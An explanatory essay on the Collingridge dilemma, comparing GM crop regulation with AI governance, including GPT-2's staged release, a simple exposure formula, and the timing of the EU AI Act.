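In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in its life, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

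European and American policies on GM crops show the risks of acting early and of acting late. European governments acted when the crops were still easy to stop but little was known about them, and so restricted crops that proved safe to eat. American regulators let herbicide-tolerant crops spread, and by the time resistant weeds appeared, too many people depended on the crops to change course easily. Scientists confirmed the first glyphosate-resistant weed in American soybean fields in 2000, when tolerant soybeans already covered more than half of the soybean area. By 2014 they covered 94 per cent, and few farmers wanted to return to older methods of weed control. Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate older weedkillers such as dicamba, which drifts onto neighbouring fields and damages other crops.

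Collingridge thought that forecasts would go on failing and that people should choose options that are easy to correct, but he did not conclude that governments should forbid whatever they cannot predict. For AI, this favours offering a model through the developer's own computers first and publishing its parameters later, if at all. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers mocked the caution, since GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. But they only had to wait nine months for the full model, whereas OpenAI could never have taken back a harmful one.

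Speed makes the dilemma worse because it shortens the time between the two stages. It does not, by itself, favour rules or freedom. Suppose that a service has *N* users and gains *g* more each month. Over *t* months, the total time that people spend exposed to it, in user-months, is

*E* = *N* × *t* + ½ × *g* × *t*².

With OpenAI's figures, *N* is 1.2 billion and *g* is about 100 million. If a fault in the service takes six months to find and remove, *E* is 9 billion user-months. If the company removes it within four days, *E* is about 0.16 billion, less than a fiftieth as much. The formula also applies to benefits. If a regulator holds back a useful improvement for six months, users lose 9 billion user-months of it. Faster growth adds the same amount to the exposure from a six-month fault and the loss from a six-month delay.

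Supporters of regulation can therefore argue that mistakes with AI affect more people before anyone corrects them, and opponents can argue the same about delays. Which argument is stronger depends on whether someone can end the mistake. A regulator can end a delay, and a company can usually end a fault in a hosted model. Nobody can limit *t* for an open-weight model, so speed is a stronger reason to check it before publication. Speed is a stronger reason against such checks when the model is hosted and its likely faults are visible and minor.

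The speed at which a technology changes also affects how long its rules stay relevant. The two main GM traits are the same today as in 1996, so a European law from 2001 still fits most GM crops on the market. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the Act's main duties will start more than seven years after that proposal. A detailed requirement written in 2021 had a good chance of being obsolete before companies had to follow it.

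This objection is strong against detailed technical requirements but weaker against broad duties, such as reporting serious incidents, which remain useful when the technology changes. It also applies to waiting for proof of harm. If lawmakers waited for harm to appear and then took several years to pass a law, as they did with the AI Act, the model that caused the harm would be long out of date, though copies of it might still be in use.
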